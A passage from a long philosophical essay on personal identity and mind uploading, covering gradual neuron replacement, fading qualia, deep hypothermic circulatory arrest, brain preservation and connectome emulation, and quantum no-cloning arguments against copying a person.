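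This is a good objection to Kurzweil, because replacing a whole brain is very different from fitting a hearing implant. It has less force against Chalmers, since the surgeons do the same thing to Dave in the last month as in the first. Hauskeller could still say that Dave disappears at some point in the process, as cooling water freezes at some point. But we can see water freeze, whereas nothing Dave says or does would tell us when he had gone. Water also freezes gradually, so the example doesn't support an all-or-nothing change in Dave.

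Hauskeller and Chalmers both doubt that a ship with new planks is a good model for Dave, for much the same reason Byrne gave about the rebuilt family home.

### A few microns or a few light years

In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) accept that gradual and instant uploading should be judged alike, and extend the argument to cases where the new brain is somewhere else. They conclude that it is inconsistent to trust gradual replacement while regarding scan-and-copy as death. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that both procedures destroy the old brain and produce the same artificial one, down to the last atom. They then consider an intermediate procedure in which billions of tiny devices settle next to the neurons and record the neurons' activity, until somebody flips a master switch and all the devices take over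 at once.

Scan-and-copy differs from the master switch in where the new brain is. But the master switch's devices also sit something like 10 to 100 microns from where the neurons were, which adds up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres over a whole brain. If a person could survive a move of microns but not one of metres, there would have to be a precise distance at which she died, or a range of distances at which she was partly herself and partly somebody new. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd, because the resulting brains would be exactly alike. They also suspect that we accept a move of microns only because we can't see it, and that much smaller aliens would draw the line elsewhere.

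The master switch differs from gradual replacement only in speed. Even replacing a whole brain over 100 days means replacing about 10,000 neurons every second, and doing it in one day means replacing about a million a second. Here too, Wiley and Koene argue, if speed mattered we would need either a precise speed at which the patient died or a range of speeds at which she partly survived. They think it simpler to suppose that neither distance nor speed matters. This shows only that a person survives both procedures or neither. Wiley and Koene believe she survives both, and they compare her to the information in a book, but this comparison has the same difficulties as the one with *Ulysses*.

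Adding up the distances proves little. If a thousand marchers each take one step forward, the parade has moved one step, not a thousand. The lack of a precise cut-off isn't decisive either, since some men are bald and others aren't, even though no precise number of hairs separates them. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, whereas the question here is whether the two ends of the series differ at all. They are right, but this means the series can't settle the question. Someone who already has a reason to think scan-and-copy is fatal can accept that there are unclear cases in the middle.

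The assumption that the two brains are exactly alike also matters less than it seems to. The double who appears in China by coincidence could be exactly like the man Pruss would have become and still not be Pruss. As Weber notes, whether somebody survives depends on what caused the later person to exist as well as on what that person is like.

### Whether Dave's experiences fade

So far we have assumed that the chips preserve consciousness. If they don't, Dave<sub>100</sub> will still insist that he has survived, but there will be no subject of experience. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers defends the assumption by asking what would follow if it were false. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Suppose there could be a robot with a chip for each of Chalmers's neurons, organised in the same way, but with no experience. Replacing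 his neurons a few at a time would eventually produce the robot, so his experience would have to vanish either suddenly or gradually.

If experience vanished suddenly as chips replaced neurons, replacing one neuron might wipe out a whole field of experience. A surgeon could then make that experience blink on and off by switching between the neuron and its chip. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because it would require a jump unlike anything in the known fundamental laws of nature.

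If experience vanished gradually, there would be somebody halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe. Joe is at a basketball game with a headache. He exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise, because his chips make him say whatever Chalmers would have said. But he sees only a tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest twinge. Joe is attentive and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this hard to believe and concludes that experience probably doesn't fade, so that the robot is conscious. He offers this as an argument from plausibility, not a proof. His companion argument, dancing qualia, tries to show that the robot's experiences would also be of the same kind as his own.

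The argument depends on chips that can do everything neurons do. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected that neurons adapt to new situations, unlike fixed components. Chalmers answers that the replacements would have to adapt too, which makes them harder to build but not impossible in principle. He accepts that if something neurons do cannot be computed, no computer could replace them in this way.

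Someone who doubts the robot's reports may also doubt Joe's. She thinks silicon can produce talk of bright red without any experience of bright red, and Joe's brain is half silicon, so she would expect him to be wrong. Chalmers relies on the fact that rational people who pay attention are usually right about what they experience, but we have learned this only from people whose brains are made of neurons.

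The philosopher John Searle describes the replacement differently in a 1992 passage that Bostrom quotes. The patient's field of experience shrinks, and he notices. When the doctors hold up a red object, he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say that he sees something red. Unlike Joe, he is right about his experience but has lost control of what he says. But every chip sends the signals that the neuron would have sent, so his brain activity is the same as if he could see, and his panic would be a new thought without any new activity to produce it.

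Bostrom suggests a third possibility, based on his idea that the quantity of an experience can be a fraction. Joe's experience of red might stay just as bright while its quantity fell. He would then be right to say that he saw bright red, and would have no reason to panic. Bostrom presents this as a gap in Chalmers's argument, not as evidence that chips lack experience.

Joe's chips are as reliable as his neurons were, unlike the parts of Bostrom's lucky computers, so we would need some other reason to expect a decline in experience. One such reason would be a theory on which the amount of experience depends on the amount of living tissue. If that theory were true, Dave would have a reason to stop after 50 months, but he could never discover it for himself.

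### Whether slowness matters

If the chips do preserve experience, we can ask what gradual replacement has that a scan lacks. Suppose technicians scan 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month without harming it, and update the records as he changes. In the hundredth month they start the finished model and destroy Dave. This takes as long as replacing his brain piece by piece, but it would not reassure anyone who feared an instant scan. In the original story, the new parts work alongside the old ones for months, but this model never works alongside Dave's brain.

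| Procedure | Takes months | New parts work with old ones | Stream of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace 1 per cent a month while Dave is awake | Yes | Yes | Unbroken, if chips preserve experience |
| Replace 1 per cent a month under anaesthetic | Yes | Yes | Interrupted |
| Scan 1 per cent a month, then start the model | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Replace every neuron at once | No | No | Disputed |

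Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its own later ones. A tree is there today largely because it was there yesterday. If a garage replaces a few faulty parts, you get your own car back, but if the mechanics scrap the whole car and assemble the same model from new parts overnight, you get a new car. Weber illustrates the role of speed with an object that has 100 parts, where a new part needs three units of time to become one of the old ones. After ten units, 97 of the parts are old if we replace one per unit, 85 if we replace five, and 70 if we replace ten. If we replace all 100 at once, there are no old parts left to take in the new ones.

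On this account, speed matters only because it affects whether one object continues to exist. Gradual replacement turns one brain from tissue into silicon, whereas the master switch and scan-and-copy both destroy one brain and leave another. Weber adds the common view that a person lasts as long as the brain that supports her mental life, or whatever takes its place. It follows that a person could survive gradual replacement but not the other two procedures, a combination of views that Olson doubted anybody held. Weber would choose gradual uploading over the alternatives and thinks this preference reasonable, but does not claim to have proved it right.

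It isn't clear why a perfect chip would need any time to become part of a brain. Perhaps it must first exchange signals with its neighbours. If so, the exchange might take only a fraction of a second, and surgeons could safely replace Dave's brain in an afternoon. The speed limit would then depend on how brains work rather than on human impatience, which partly answers Wiley and Koene's suspicion. Cases close to the limit would still be unclear. Weber accepts this, since the same is true of cars and trees, and suggests that we resist it in our own case because we imagine our survival from the inside and can't picture a borderline experience.

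The master switch is a harder case than Weber acknowledges. Until someone flips it, the devices track the neurons, so what they do just after the flip depends on what the neurons were doing just before. If Dave was halfway through a sentence, he, or somebody just like him, would finish it. Weber can say that one object has passed its state to another, but people who care about the thought and not about what is having it will see no reason to regret the loss of the first object.

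Other views of what we are give different answers. If we are animals, Dave can have his brain replaced at any speed, as long as the new parts keep his body alive, because the animal is still there. A scan that destroyed his body would kill him. If what matters is an unbroken stream of experience, Dave's survival depends on whether the master switch would break it. The philosopher Barry Dainton thinks that gradual uploading preserves the stream but destructive scanning does not. Wiley and Koene ask what could break the stream when the resulting brain is exactly the same, and Wiley's *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* (2019) returns to the objection that scan-and-copy would interrupt it. Chalmers thinks continuity of consciousness is a good guide to survival but perhaps not an infallible one, since we can at least conceive of a single stream that belongs to one subject at the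 start and another at the end.

Dave's surgeons would probably not keep him awake for a hundred operations. If they anaesthetised him each time, one brain would continue to exist throughout, but his stream of experience would stop and start again every month. If he needs an unbroken stream to survive, the first anaesthetic kills him, even if the surgeons then replace nothing.

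## A brain that stops and starts again

Almost nobody believes that an anaesthetic kills the patient, even though her stream of experience stops. A break of this kind can interrupt three different things:

- Experience continues if there is one unbroken stream, in which each moment leads into the next.
- Brain activity continues if neurons go on sending signals to one another, whether or not anybody is experiencing anything.
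- Brain structure continues if the same living neurons keep the same connections, whether or not they are sending signals.

| | Experience | Brain activity | Brain structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamless sleep | Stops, on the usual view | Continues | Continues |
| Deep general anaesthesia | Usually stops | Stops for seconds at a time | Continues |
| Surgery on a chilled patient without circulation | Stops, as far as anyone can tell | Can stop for half an hour or more | Continues |
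| Destructive scan and copy | Stops | Stops | Ends, and a new brain has the same pattern |

### Sleep and anaesthesia

It is not certain that experience stops in dreamless sleep. According to *Why have neuroscientists thought that consciousness disappears during dreamless sleep?*, the usual reason for thinking it does is that parts of the brain that exchange signals in waking life largely stop doing so. But this shows that consciousness has gone only if a theory such as integrated information theory is right. In *Dreamless Sleep, the Embodied Mind, and Consciousness*, Thompson discusses a debate in classical Indian philosophy, in which the Advaita Vedānta and Yoga schools held that consciousness is present in dreamless sleep and the Nyāya school held that it is absent. He thinks the debate casts doubt on defining consciousness as whatever disappears in dreamless sleep. Scientists who start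 from that definition could never discover that some consciousness remains.

High doses of an anaesthetic also make the brain's activity intermittent. *Protective down-regulated states in the human brain* describes flat stretches alternating with bursts of activity over periods of 10 to 20 seconds. The flat stretches lengthen as the anaesthesia deepens, according to *Etiology of Burst Suppression EEG Patterns*. As far as scalp electrodes can show, a patient's brain may therefore stop and restart many times during one operation.

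### Cooling the brain until it is silent

Surgeons who repair the aorta, the body's main artery, sometimes have to stop the flow of blood. A warm brain would soon be damaged without blood flow, so they first cool the patient with the heart-lung machine that is pumping the blood, then switch it off. This procedure is called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* defines deep hypothermia as 14.1 to 20 °C and estimates that surgeons can safely stop the circulation for 20 to 30 minutes at these temperatures.

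Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, recorded the brain activity of 109 patients as they cooled. On average, the activity began to alternate between bursts and flat stretches, as in deep anaesthesia, at 24.4 °C and disappeared at 17.8 °C. Patients varied widely, and only 60 per cent had no detectable activity by the time they had reached 18 °C or had been cooling for 30 minutes. The researchers could be sure that activity had stopped only below 12.5 °C or after more than 50 minutes of cooling. *A Systematic Review of How Cardiopulmonary Bypass Parameters Influence Electroencephalogram Signals* gives an even wider range of temperatures at which activity disappears, from 7.2 to 23.1 °C in the oesophagus.

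Not every patient who has this operation is an example of a brain that stops. At 20 °C, 75 to 88 per cent of patients still show some brain activity, although losing their blood supply may then stop it. The clearest examples are patients whose surgeons keep cooling until the recording is flat. According to OpenAnesthesia, a brain at 17 °C uses less than a tenth of the oxygen it uses at normal body temperature. The neurons are still alive, but they use this oxygen only to keep themselves intact, not to signal.

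*Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ross, Jan and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for signs of experience during the operation. The researchers enrolled 36 patients, whose lowest temperature averaged 19.7 °C, and obtained usable recordings of brain activity from nine. Eight of these recordings were already flat in the five minutes before circulation stopped, and all nine were flat for five minutes after it resumed. The flat period can therefore be ten minutes or more longer than the arrest. During the arrest, three patients showed slow waves of a kind common in deep sleep.

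While the circulation was stopped, headphones repeatedly played the words "apple, pear, banana". None of the 35 patients interviewed afterwards remembered hearing them. When the interviewers asked for the first three fruits that came to mind, three patients named apple, pear and banana. Three others had memories they connected with the operation, such as Australian voices shouting or a conversation with God.

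Ross and colleagues suggest that some patients may have had a degree of consciousness, but this evidence is weak. Many people would name apples, pears and bananas anyway if asked for fruits, as the researchers acknowledge, and nobody put the same question to people who had not heard the recording. The memories could date from before the arrest or from the confused hours after it. All three patients had flat recordings while blood was still flowing and again after it returned. It would be strange for a cold brain to become active only when its oxygen supply stopped, so the slow waves may have come from another source, such as electrical interference.

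A flat recording has limits too. McDevitt, Gul and colleagues (2022), in *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest*, reviewed 40 studies with 3,287 patients and found that researchers often defined silence as less than 2 microvolts for two or three minutes. The studies used between 2 and 21 electrodes. Scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of many neurons, so a few could keep firing unnoticed, especially deep in the brain. *Between life and death* argues that the only valid test is to show that the neurons underneath are also silent, which surgeons have no reason to do in these patients. No recording can rule out that a patient had a brief experience and forgot it.

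### How patients are afterwards

In a companion paper, Stecker and colleagues report that as the brain warms up, its responses to stimulation return first, then bursts of activity, and finally continuous activity. Patients who had to be warmer before continuous activity returned had a higher risk of neurological impairment, by a factor of about 1.56 for each extra degree.

Most patients nevertheless recover their abilities, and their memories do not seem to depend on uninterrupted activity. For *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, Percy, Widman and colleagues interviewed 29 patients with mentally demanding lives, and people who knew them, and concluded that the operation had left the patients' cognitive abilities intact. Interviews can miss small losses. For *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, Chau, Friedman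 and colleagues compared the test scores of 29 patients who had aortic surgery with circulatory arrest and 33 who had it without. Eleven patients in the first group and 13 in the second had new deficits, including some loss of memory. The length of the arrest made no difference, which suggests that the surgery caused the deficits, not the pause.

HealthDay reports a randomised trial with a similar result. Alain Vuylsteke and colleagues operated on 74 patients, stopping the circulation for up to 20 minutes at 20 °C in one group and keeping blood flowing to the brain in the other. Twelve weeks later, the second group did no better on cognitive tests than the first.

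The operation can still do harm. Studies reviewed by McDevitt and colleagues report neurological problems, from confusion to paralysis, in 0 to 21 per cent of patients. Reich, Uysal and colleagues note in *Neuropsychologic outcome after deep hypothermic circulatory arrest in adults* that children have had lasting cognitive deficits after long arrests. In a small trial described in *Advanced organ protection strategies in aortic arch surgery*, brain scans showed new damage in 45 per cent of patients cooled to about 20 °C and in all of those kept at about 26 °C, even though the second group's brains went on receiving blood.

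### Dainton's capacity for experience

Some philosophers think our survival depends on consciousness itself, not on memory or the body. Dainton and Bayne defend a view of this kind in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*. It is hard to imagine your present stream of experience continuing without you, even if someone erased your memories.

Duncan (2019), in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, tries to show that this is more than an intuition. Thinking that 2 + 2 = 4 takes at least a few milliseconds, and you can be certain that you are the one thinking it, so you can be certain that you existed for as long as the thought lasted. The same is true from each moment to the next, so an unbroken stream of consciousness is enough for survival. But suppose surgeons could divide somebody's stream halfway through the thought. Two people would finish it,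 each certain of having been there from the start. They could not both be right, so this certainty can be mistaken if a stream can divide.

Even if an unbroken stream of consciousness is enough for a subject to survive, it may not be necessary. Duncan points out that he took a nap and "made it through". He and Dainton therefore say that only the capacity for consciousness has to continue. In *From Phenomenal Selves to Hyperselves*, Dainton (2015) goes further and says that a subject of experience is nothing more than such a capacity. On this view, Ruth's abilities to see, hear and feel pain belong to one subject because, if they were active together, they would contribute to one unified stream. She keeps these abilities while she sleeps, just as a car keeps its top speed while parked.

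In a review of Dainton's *The Phenomenal Self* (2008), Uzgalis (2008) objects that many people could have the same range of possible experiences. If so, we can't use that range to tell which of the people who wake up tomorrow is Ruth, and an exact replica of her would also count as Ruth. Dainton's later account has an answer, because he says that a capacity's identity also depends on its particular physical basis. Ruth and the replica have different brains, so their capacities are different.

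The chilled patient is a harder case than the sleeper, because no noise or pain could wake her. Duncan holds that a person has the capacity for consciousness if appropriate stimulation would make her conscious. Alarm clocks, splashes of cold water and CPR count as stimulation, but replacing or rearranging the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness does not. Warming a patient and restarting her circulation seems more like CPR than a transplant, so Duncan can say that she keeps her capacity for consciousness while she is chilled.

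Dainton and Bayne also allow a person to survive if her brain would recover the capacity by itself under normal conditions. This covers many comas, but not a patient at 17 °C without circulation, who would die if left on the table. Dainton has considered requiring only that fairly minor changes would restore the capacity. The patient easily meets this looser requirement, but Dainton admits that there is no clear point at which changes stop being minor. Loosening the requirement also weakens the original case for the view. We were sure that Ruth survives as long as her experience goes on, but it is much less obvious that she survives because something in her head could be repaired.

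### The stream itself, or the organism

The philosopher Galen Strawson ties the subject to experience. He thinks our streams of consciousness are much shorter than we suppose, and that a subject lasts only a fraction of a second. But even if a stream lasts all day, any view that ties the subject to it implies that dreamless sleep ends one subject and another wakes with her memories. Johan Gustafsson has tried to avoid this by suggesting that the last experience before sleep can join directly onto the first one after it. His evidence is reports from a handful of people about what waking up is like. Even if he is right about sleep, a single failure of these experiences to join would end a person's existence without anyone noticing.

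The clinical evidence cannot refute Strawson, because a new subject with the old memories would do just as well on the tests. But if he is right, a new subject already replaces the old one every night, and few of us mind. Anyone who accepts that calmly has no special reason to fear the interruption in a destructive scan.

Sleep is no problem for people who think that we are organisms, because a sleeping animal is still an animal. Circulatory arrest during surgery is a harder case, because the patient has no heartbeat, she isn't breathing, and her brain may show no electrical activity. People who hold this view can answer that her cells are still alive and still organised as one animal, whose life processes have almost stopped. If they said instead that the animal had died, they would have to accept either that she came back to life or that a different person woke up after the surgery.

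People who think personal identity depends on psychological continuity can say that memories and character persist in the connections between neurons while the neurons are inactive. Believers in souls could not determine from electrode recordings whether the patient's soul had remained.

### What the pause shows about a rebuilt brain

Suppose that surgeons have cooled a patient until her brain was silent, and that she has recovered. The argument from her case to scan-and-copy begins like this:

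1. The woman who wakes up is the woman who had the operation.
2. Her experience and her brain activity stopped in between.
3. So a person can survive a gap in both.

If this is right, nobody can object to scan-and-copy merely because the stream of experience stops or the neurons stop firing. One could question step 2, since some neurons may have kept firing where the electrodes could not detect them. But the patient's survival seems unlikely to depend on a few stray signals that played no part in her thoughts or memories.

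The argument does not show that she would survive having her brain destroyed and rebuilt, because her brain was there the whole time. If a plant survives a month in a dark cupboard while somebody waters it, we learn that it can live that long without light, but not that it can live without water. Everyone who has recovered from circulatory arrest has kept the same living neurons, so their recoveries don't show whether a person needs those neurons to survive.

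The memory tests don't help either, because a replica of the patient would also pass them. Her family believes she is the same person because she has the same body and brain as the woman the surgeons wheeled into the operating theatre, not because she passed the tests. Her recovery doesn't show that memories and abilities are enough for survival, since she also kept her body and brain.

The two cases also differ in what lasts through the gap. The patient's neurons keep their connections, and the same brain produces the new activity when it warms up. This is the immanent causation that Weber thinks a lasting object needs. After a destructive scan, only a record exists until somebody builds another brain from it. This difference is decisive on Dainton's account, because in the meantime nothing exists that could have an experience if woken, and building a whole brain is not a minor repair. It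 may not matter to people who accept any reliable cause of psychological continuity. Chemical preservation falls between the two cases, since it is meant to keep a brain's structure after its cells have died.

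## A brain preserved, scanned and rebuilt

Ruth's imaginary machine reads her brain in a few minutes and builds another straight away. People who want to attempt something like this in reality expect decades or centuries to pass between the two stages, so they first have to stop a dead brain from decaying. Their plan has five steps:

1. Soon after the heart stops, technicians pump a fixative such as glutaraldehyde through the brain's blood vessels. It links proteins to one another, which kills the cells but holds them in place. The technicians then add cryoprotectants, which prevent ice crystals, and cool the brain for storage.
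2. Someone later cuts the brain into extremely thin layers and photographs each one with an electron microscope.
3. People or software follow every nerve fibre from image to image and note where it meets other neurons. The result is a wiring map, or connectome.
4. A fixed neuron sends no signals, so researchers have to infer how it used to behave from its shape, its chemistry and recordings of similar living cells.
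5. A computer runs a model with the same wiring and the same behaviour in each cell.

Nobody has yet imaged, traced and run the whole brain of any mammal.

### Preserving the brain

The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth founded the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010 and offered $100,000 to anyone who could preserve a large mammal's brain so well that researchers could trace each synapse back to its neurons. Cryonics organisations, which store the dead at very low temperatures, had not shown they could do this. Their cryoprotectants draw water out of the brain, and according to *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, this may leave the tissue too compressed to check for damage.

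Aurelia Song fixed the brain first, which gave her time to add the cryoprotectants slowly. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, Song (2026) recalls that Hayworth watched her preserve a rabbit and a pig over three days and put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he had to leave them. He then imaged randomly chosen pieces at resolutions of 8 and 16 nanometres. A synapse is about 100 nanometres wide, so he and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung could follow neurons through the images. They awarded Song the prize.

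The researchers used samples because nobody can image a whole pig brain in such detail. For a human brain, storing one byte for each 8-nanometre cube of tissue would take more than two billion terabytes.

Song's original method has to begin while the heart is still beating, which the law does not allow in people. At her company, Nectome, she has since adapted it for patients who choose a medically assisted death. Blood vessels become harder to flush once circulation stops, and she estimates the limit at about 12 minutes, based on experiments on rats. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026), which summarises Nectome's preprint on pigs, puts the limit at 14 minutes. In one pig, the team finished the surgery in four and a half minutes and obtained images in which the brain's wiring appears traceable.

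In a further test, Song preserved a rat five minutes after its heart had stopped, while Andrew Critch of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-making organisation, watched. She kept half the brain at −32 °C overnight and put the other half in an oven at 60 °C. Critch chose slices from both halves at random and consulted several neuroscientists. He judged that the wiring was traceable in both and that the heat had made almost no difference, and recommended a $550,000 investment in Nectome. The company estimates that storage at about −35 °C would degrade key molecules by only 0.1 per cent in 6,000 years, a figure calculated from chemistry rather than observed.

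Results in people have been much worse. The best-preserved human brain Song has seen belonged to a man of 46 with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. She began preserving it about 90 minutes after his death, and Hayworth does not think anyone could trace its wiring. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* (German, Grotemeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman with the same disease whose brain doctors in Germany removed 20 hours after her death. They could still see synapses, but the tissue was full of small cavities. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* reports that organisations have preserved several hundred people and revived none of them. Song's results give little reason to expect that anyone could trace the wiring of those whose preservation began late.

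A different line of research tries to keep the cells alive. German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026), in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, cooled slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, without fixative until they turned to glass. When they warmed the slices after up to seven days, the neurons signalled again. Repeated stimulation strengthened one set of connections by 38 per cent, compared with 58 per cent in fresh slices, a difference that could be due to chance.

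The slices were a third of a millimetre thick and cooled at an estimated 130 °C per second, a rate that would be impossible deep inside a human brain. If somebody found a way to preserve and revive Ruth's whole brain like this, her case would be like that of the chilled surgical patient, because the same neurons would start working again. Fixation rules that out unless some future technology can undo it and repair the cells. Without that technology, her brain could only be copied.

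### From a wiring map to a moving fly

In 1986, biologists published a nearly complete wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They now have maps of whole fruit fly brains, but only of fragments of mammal brains. The largest of these, which the MICrONS project published in 2025, covers a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about half a billion synapses. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

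In March 2026 the company Eon Systems demonstrated a model of a fruit fly's brain connected to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) gives its size as 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses. Each neuron works much like a page in Tom's book about Einstein, except that the total of its incoming signals drains away over time. Suppose a neuron needs 0.8 to fire and receives 0.5. If that has drained to 0.4 when another 0.5 arrives, the total reaches 0.9 and the neuron fires. If the second signal arrives when only 0.2 is left, the total reaches 0.7 and the neuron doesn't fire.

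The simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, with a reported accuracy of 91 per cent. The walking is weaker evidence for the brain model than it looks, because the software that moves the simulated body can make it walk without any brain attached. The fly also cannot remember anything, because the strengths of its connections never change, unlike those in Tom's book.

A map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, followed in September 2026. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) reports that programmers put versions of the fly's nervous system into video games and trading software within weeks. Pinheiro stresses that this is not mind uploading. Flies groom themselves without learning how, so a model that grooms shows that the wiring common to fruit flies carries some of their instincts. To bring back Ruth, a model would have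 to recover what only she had learned.

### Whether the structure holds the memories

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists in the autumn of 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). Of those who answered, 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in their strengths. Only 45.6 per cent agreed that someone could in principle read a particular memory, such as a password, from a static map of a whole brain, even one that included individual molecules, and about a third disagreed. Some 46.5 per cent thought that a reader would also need recordings of brain activity, which is consistent with thinking that connections store memories.

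The researchers then asked the neuroscientists to suppose that Song's original method had worked perfectly on a laboratory animal.

| Question | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Could anyone decode at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain? | 41% |
| Could an emulation reproduce the animal's memories, using recordings from other animals of its species? | 40% |
| Could it do so using recordings from the same animal's brain cells? | 62% |

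Estimates of the chance of decoding clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent, with few near 50, so the median does not show how much people disagreed. Memory specialists gave a lower median than the others, 30 per cent against 50, though this difference may be due to chance. The neuroscientists' median estimate of the year by which an emulation was as likely as not to exist was 2045 for the roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human being.

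These numbers are a rough guide to opinion. Only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the other neuroscientists replied. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the answer. The questions also assumed a quality of preservation that nobody has achieved in a person.

Many synapses sit on tiny spines on the receiving neuron. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention that in the mature hippocampus these spines disappear in the cold and return in the same places when the tissue warms. Patients who recover from circulatory arrest keep their memories, so something else may preserve the information while the spines are gone. A scan that recorded only which spines were present could miss that information.

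### Why nobody can copy a quantum state

Philosophers often imagine a replica that matches the original down to the last atom. Physics limits how close the match could be, because no machine can copy an unknown quantum state under the no-cloning theorem. A quantum state is the fullest description that quantum mechanics gives of a physical system.

Suppose a particle can be in state A or state B, which a measurement can always tell apart. It can also be in a superposition, A + B, for which a measurement gives A half the time and B half the time. (The full notation includes a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, but the proof works without it.) Quantum processes are linear, meaning that what a machine does to A + B is the sum of what it does to A and what it does to B. The proof is then short:

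1. Suppose a machine can copy any state onto a blank particle. It turns A into AA, and B into BB.
2. Because the process is linear, the machine turns A + B into AA + BB.
3. But two copies of A + B would be (A + B)(A + B) = AA + AB + BA + BB.
4. These are different states. If we measure both particles in AA + BB, the results always match, whereas for two real copies they would differ half the time.
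5. So no machine can copy every state.

The theorem allows copying A or B when those are the only possibilities, which is why we can copy letters and computer files. A wiring map is information of the same kind, so Hayworth's plan doesn't conflict with the theorem. The theorem would matter only if rebuilding Ruth required her exact quantum state.

### Moving a state without copying it

Physicists can move an unknown state from one particle to another by quantum teleportation. The sender on Earth and the receiver on Mars begin with one particle each from an entangled pair, which has a joint state that neither particle has alone. Write (*a*, *b*) for the state to be sent, where *a* is the amount of A in the superposition and *b* the amount of B. The sender makes a joint measurement on the particle in that state and her half of the pair. There are four equally likely results, and each leaves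 the particle on Mars in a different version of the original state:

| Sender's result | Particle on Mars | Correction the receiver makes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (*a*, *b*) | None |
| 2 | (*a*, −*b*) | Reverse the sign of B |
| 3 | (*b*, *a*) | Swap A and B |
| 4 | (−*b*, *a*) | Swap A and B, then reverse the sign of B |

The sender radios her result to Mars, and the receiver makes the correction. The four results are equally likely whatever *a* and *b* are, so the sender learns nothing about the state she has sent. Her measurement also leaves the two particles on Earth in a joint state that depends on the result but not on *a* or *b*. If the original had survived, there would be two copies of an unknown state, which the no-cloning theorem rules out.

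Parfit's scanner measures the traveller and sends a description. A machine that instead teleported the traveller's whole quantum state could not leave the original alive, so the Branch-Line Case could never happen with it.

### Whether the uncopyable details matter

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2016), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raises the possibility that a person cannot be copied in this way, because duplicating someone's subjective identity might require a match down to the quantum level. If it does, there could never be two Ruths with an equal claim to be the woman who ate the breakfast. Aaronson does not claim to have shown that identity requires such a match.

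Knight (2020), in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, tries to prove that nobody can copy a conscious state, whether or not quantum details matter. For the sake of argument, he assumes that a certain physical state is enough to produce the conscious state of a woman named Alice, and that any conscious state it develops into is also hers. He also assumes that technicians can recreate the physical state in other places. Suppose they do so on two planets so far apart that no signal can pass between the copies during the experiment. Both copies begin with the same experience, but then random events make their experiences differ. Knight sees only three possibilities:

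- Alice has neither of the later experiences. He rejects this because either copy alone would have been enough for her to continue, and nothing on one planet can affect the other.
- Alice has both. He rejects this because her experience would depend on events on two planets at once, with no signal to connect them.
- Alice has only one. He rejects this because nothing could settle which. The earlier copy can't have priority, because according to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which copy came first.

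Knight concludes that copying a conscious state is impossible. He argues similarly about copies made one after the other, because what Alice experienced in the earlier copy would depend on whether somebody made another later. Anyone can copy a program, so he infers that running a program cannot produce consciousness and that mind uploading is probably impossible.

Knight's reason for rejecting the second possibility is weak. Supporters of branching identity would say that Alice continues on both planets but never has the two experiences together. Each experience then depends only on events on its own planet, so no signal is needed. Knight sets aside Parfit's and Zuboff's arguments about division because they assume that copying is possible, which is what he wants to disprove. But he also assumes it, to derive a contradiction, so he has to show that their descriptions of the result are contradictory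 too. His point about relativity does count against anyone who says that the first replica to wake up is the traveller.

The usual reply to worries about quantum states is that brains don't seem to depend on them. *Not All Theories of Consciousness Are Created Equal*, a post on the Brain Preservation Foundation's blog, goes further, saying that neuroscience has shown quantum mechanics to be irrelevant to consciousness. Most neuroscientists seem to agree at least about memory, since only 5.2 per cent of those surveyed thought that reading a memory would require quantum-level properties. The exact state of a warm brain also changes constantly, and cooling a patient to 17 °C and rewarming her must rearrange a great many molecules, yet she wakes with her memories.

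Someone who takes Aaronson's possibility seriously could answer that the patient's quantum state can change, as long as a single physical system carries it forward and nobody copies it. On this view, a copy without the quantum details might remember and behave just as Ruth does but would not be Ruth, a claim that experiments on how brains work cannot test.

### Whether Ruth would wake up

Song reports that Hayworth considers preservation like hers overwhelmingly likely to capture the information needed to restore a person. He therefore regards brain preservation as a possible way to survive death, even though the microscope would destroy the brain. The post on the foundation's blog defends this view by arguing that identity can branch, and it cites split-brain patients as proof. But nobody has established that these patients have two streams of experience, as the disagreement between Pinto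 and his critics shows. The post also says there is more room for doubt about whether an upload would be the same person than about whether it would be conscious.

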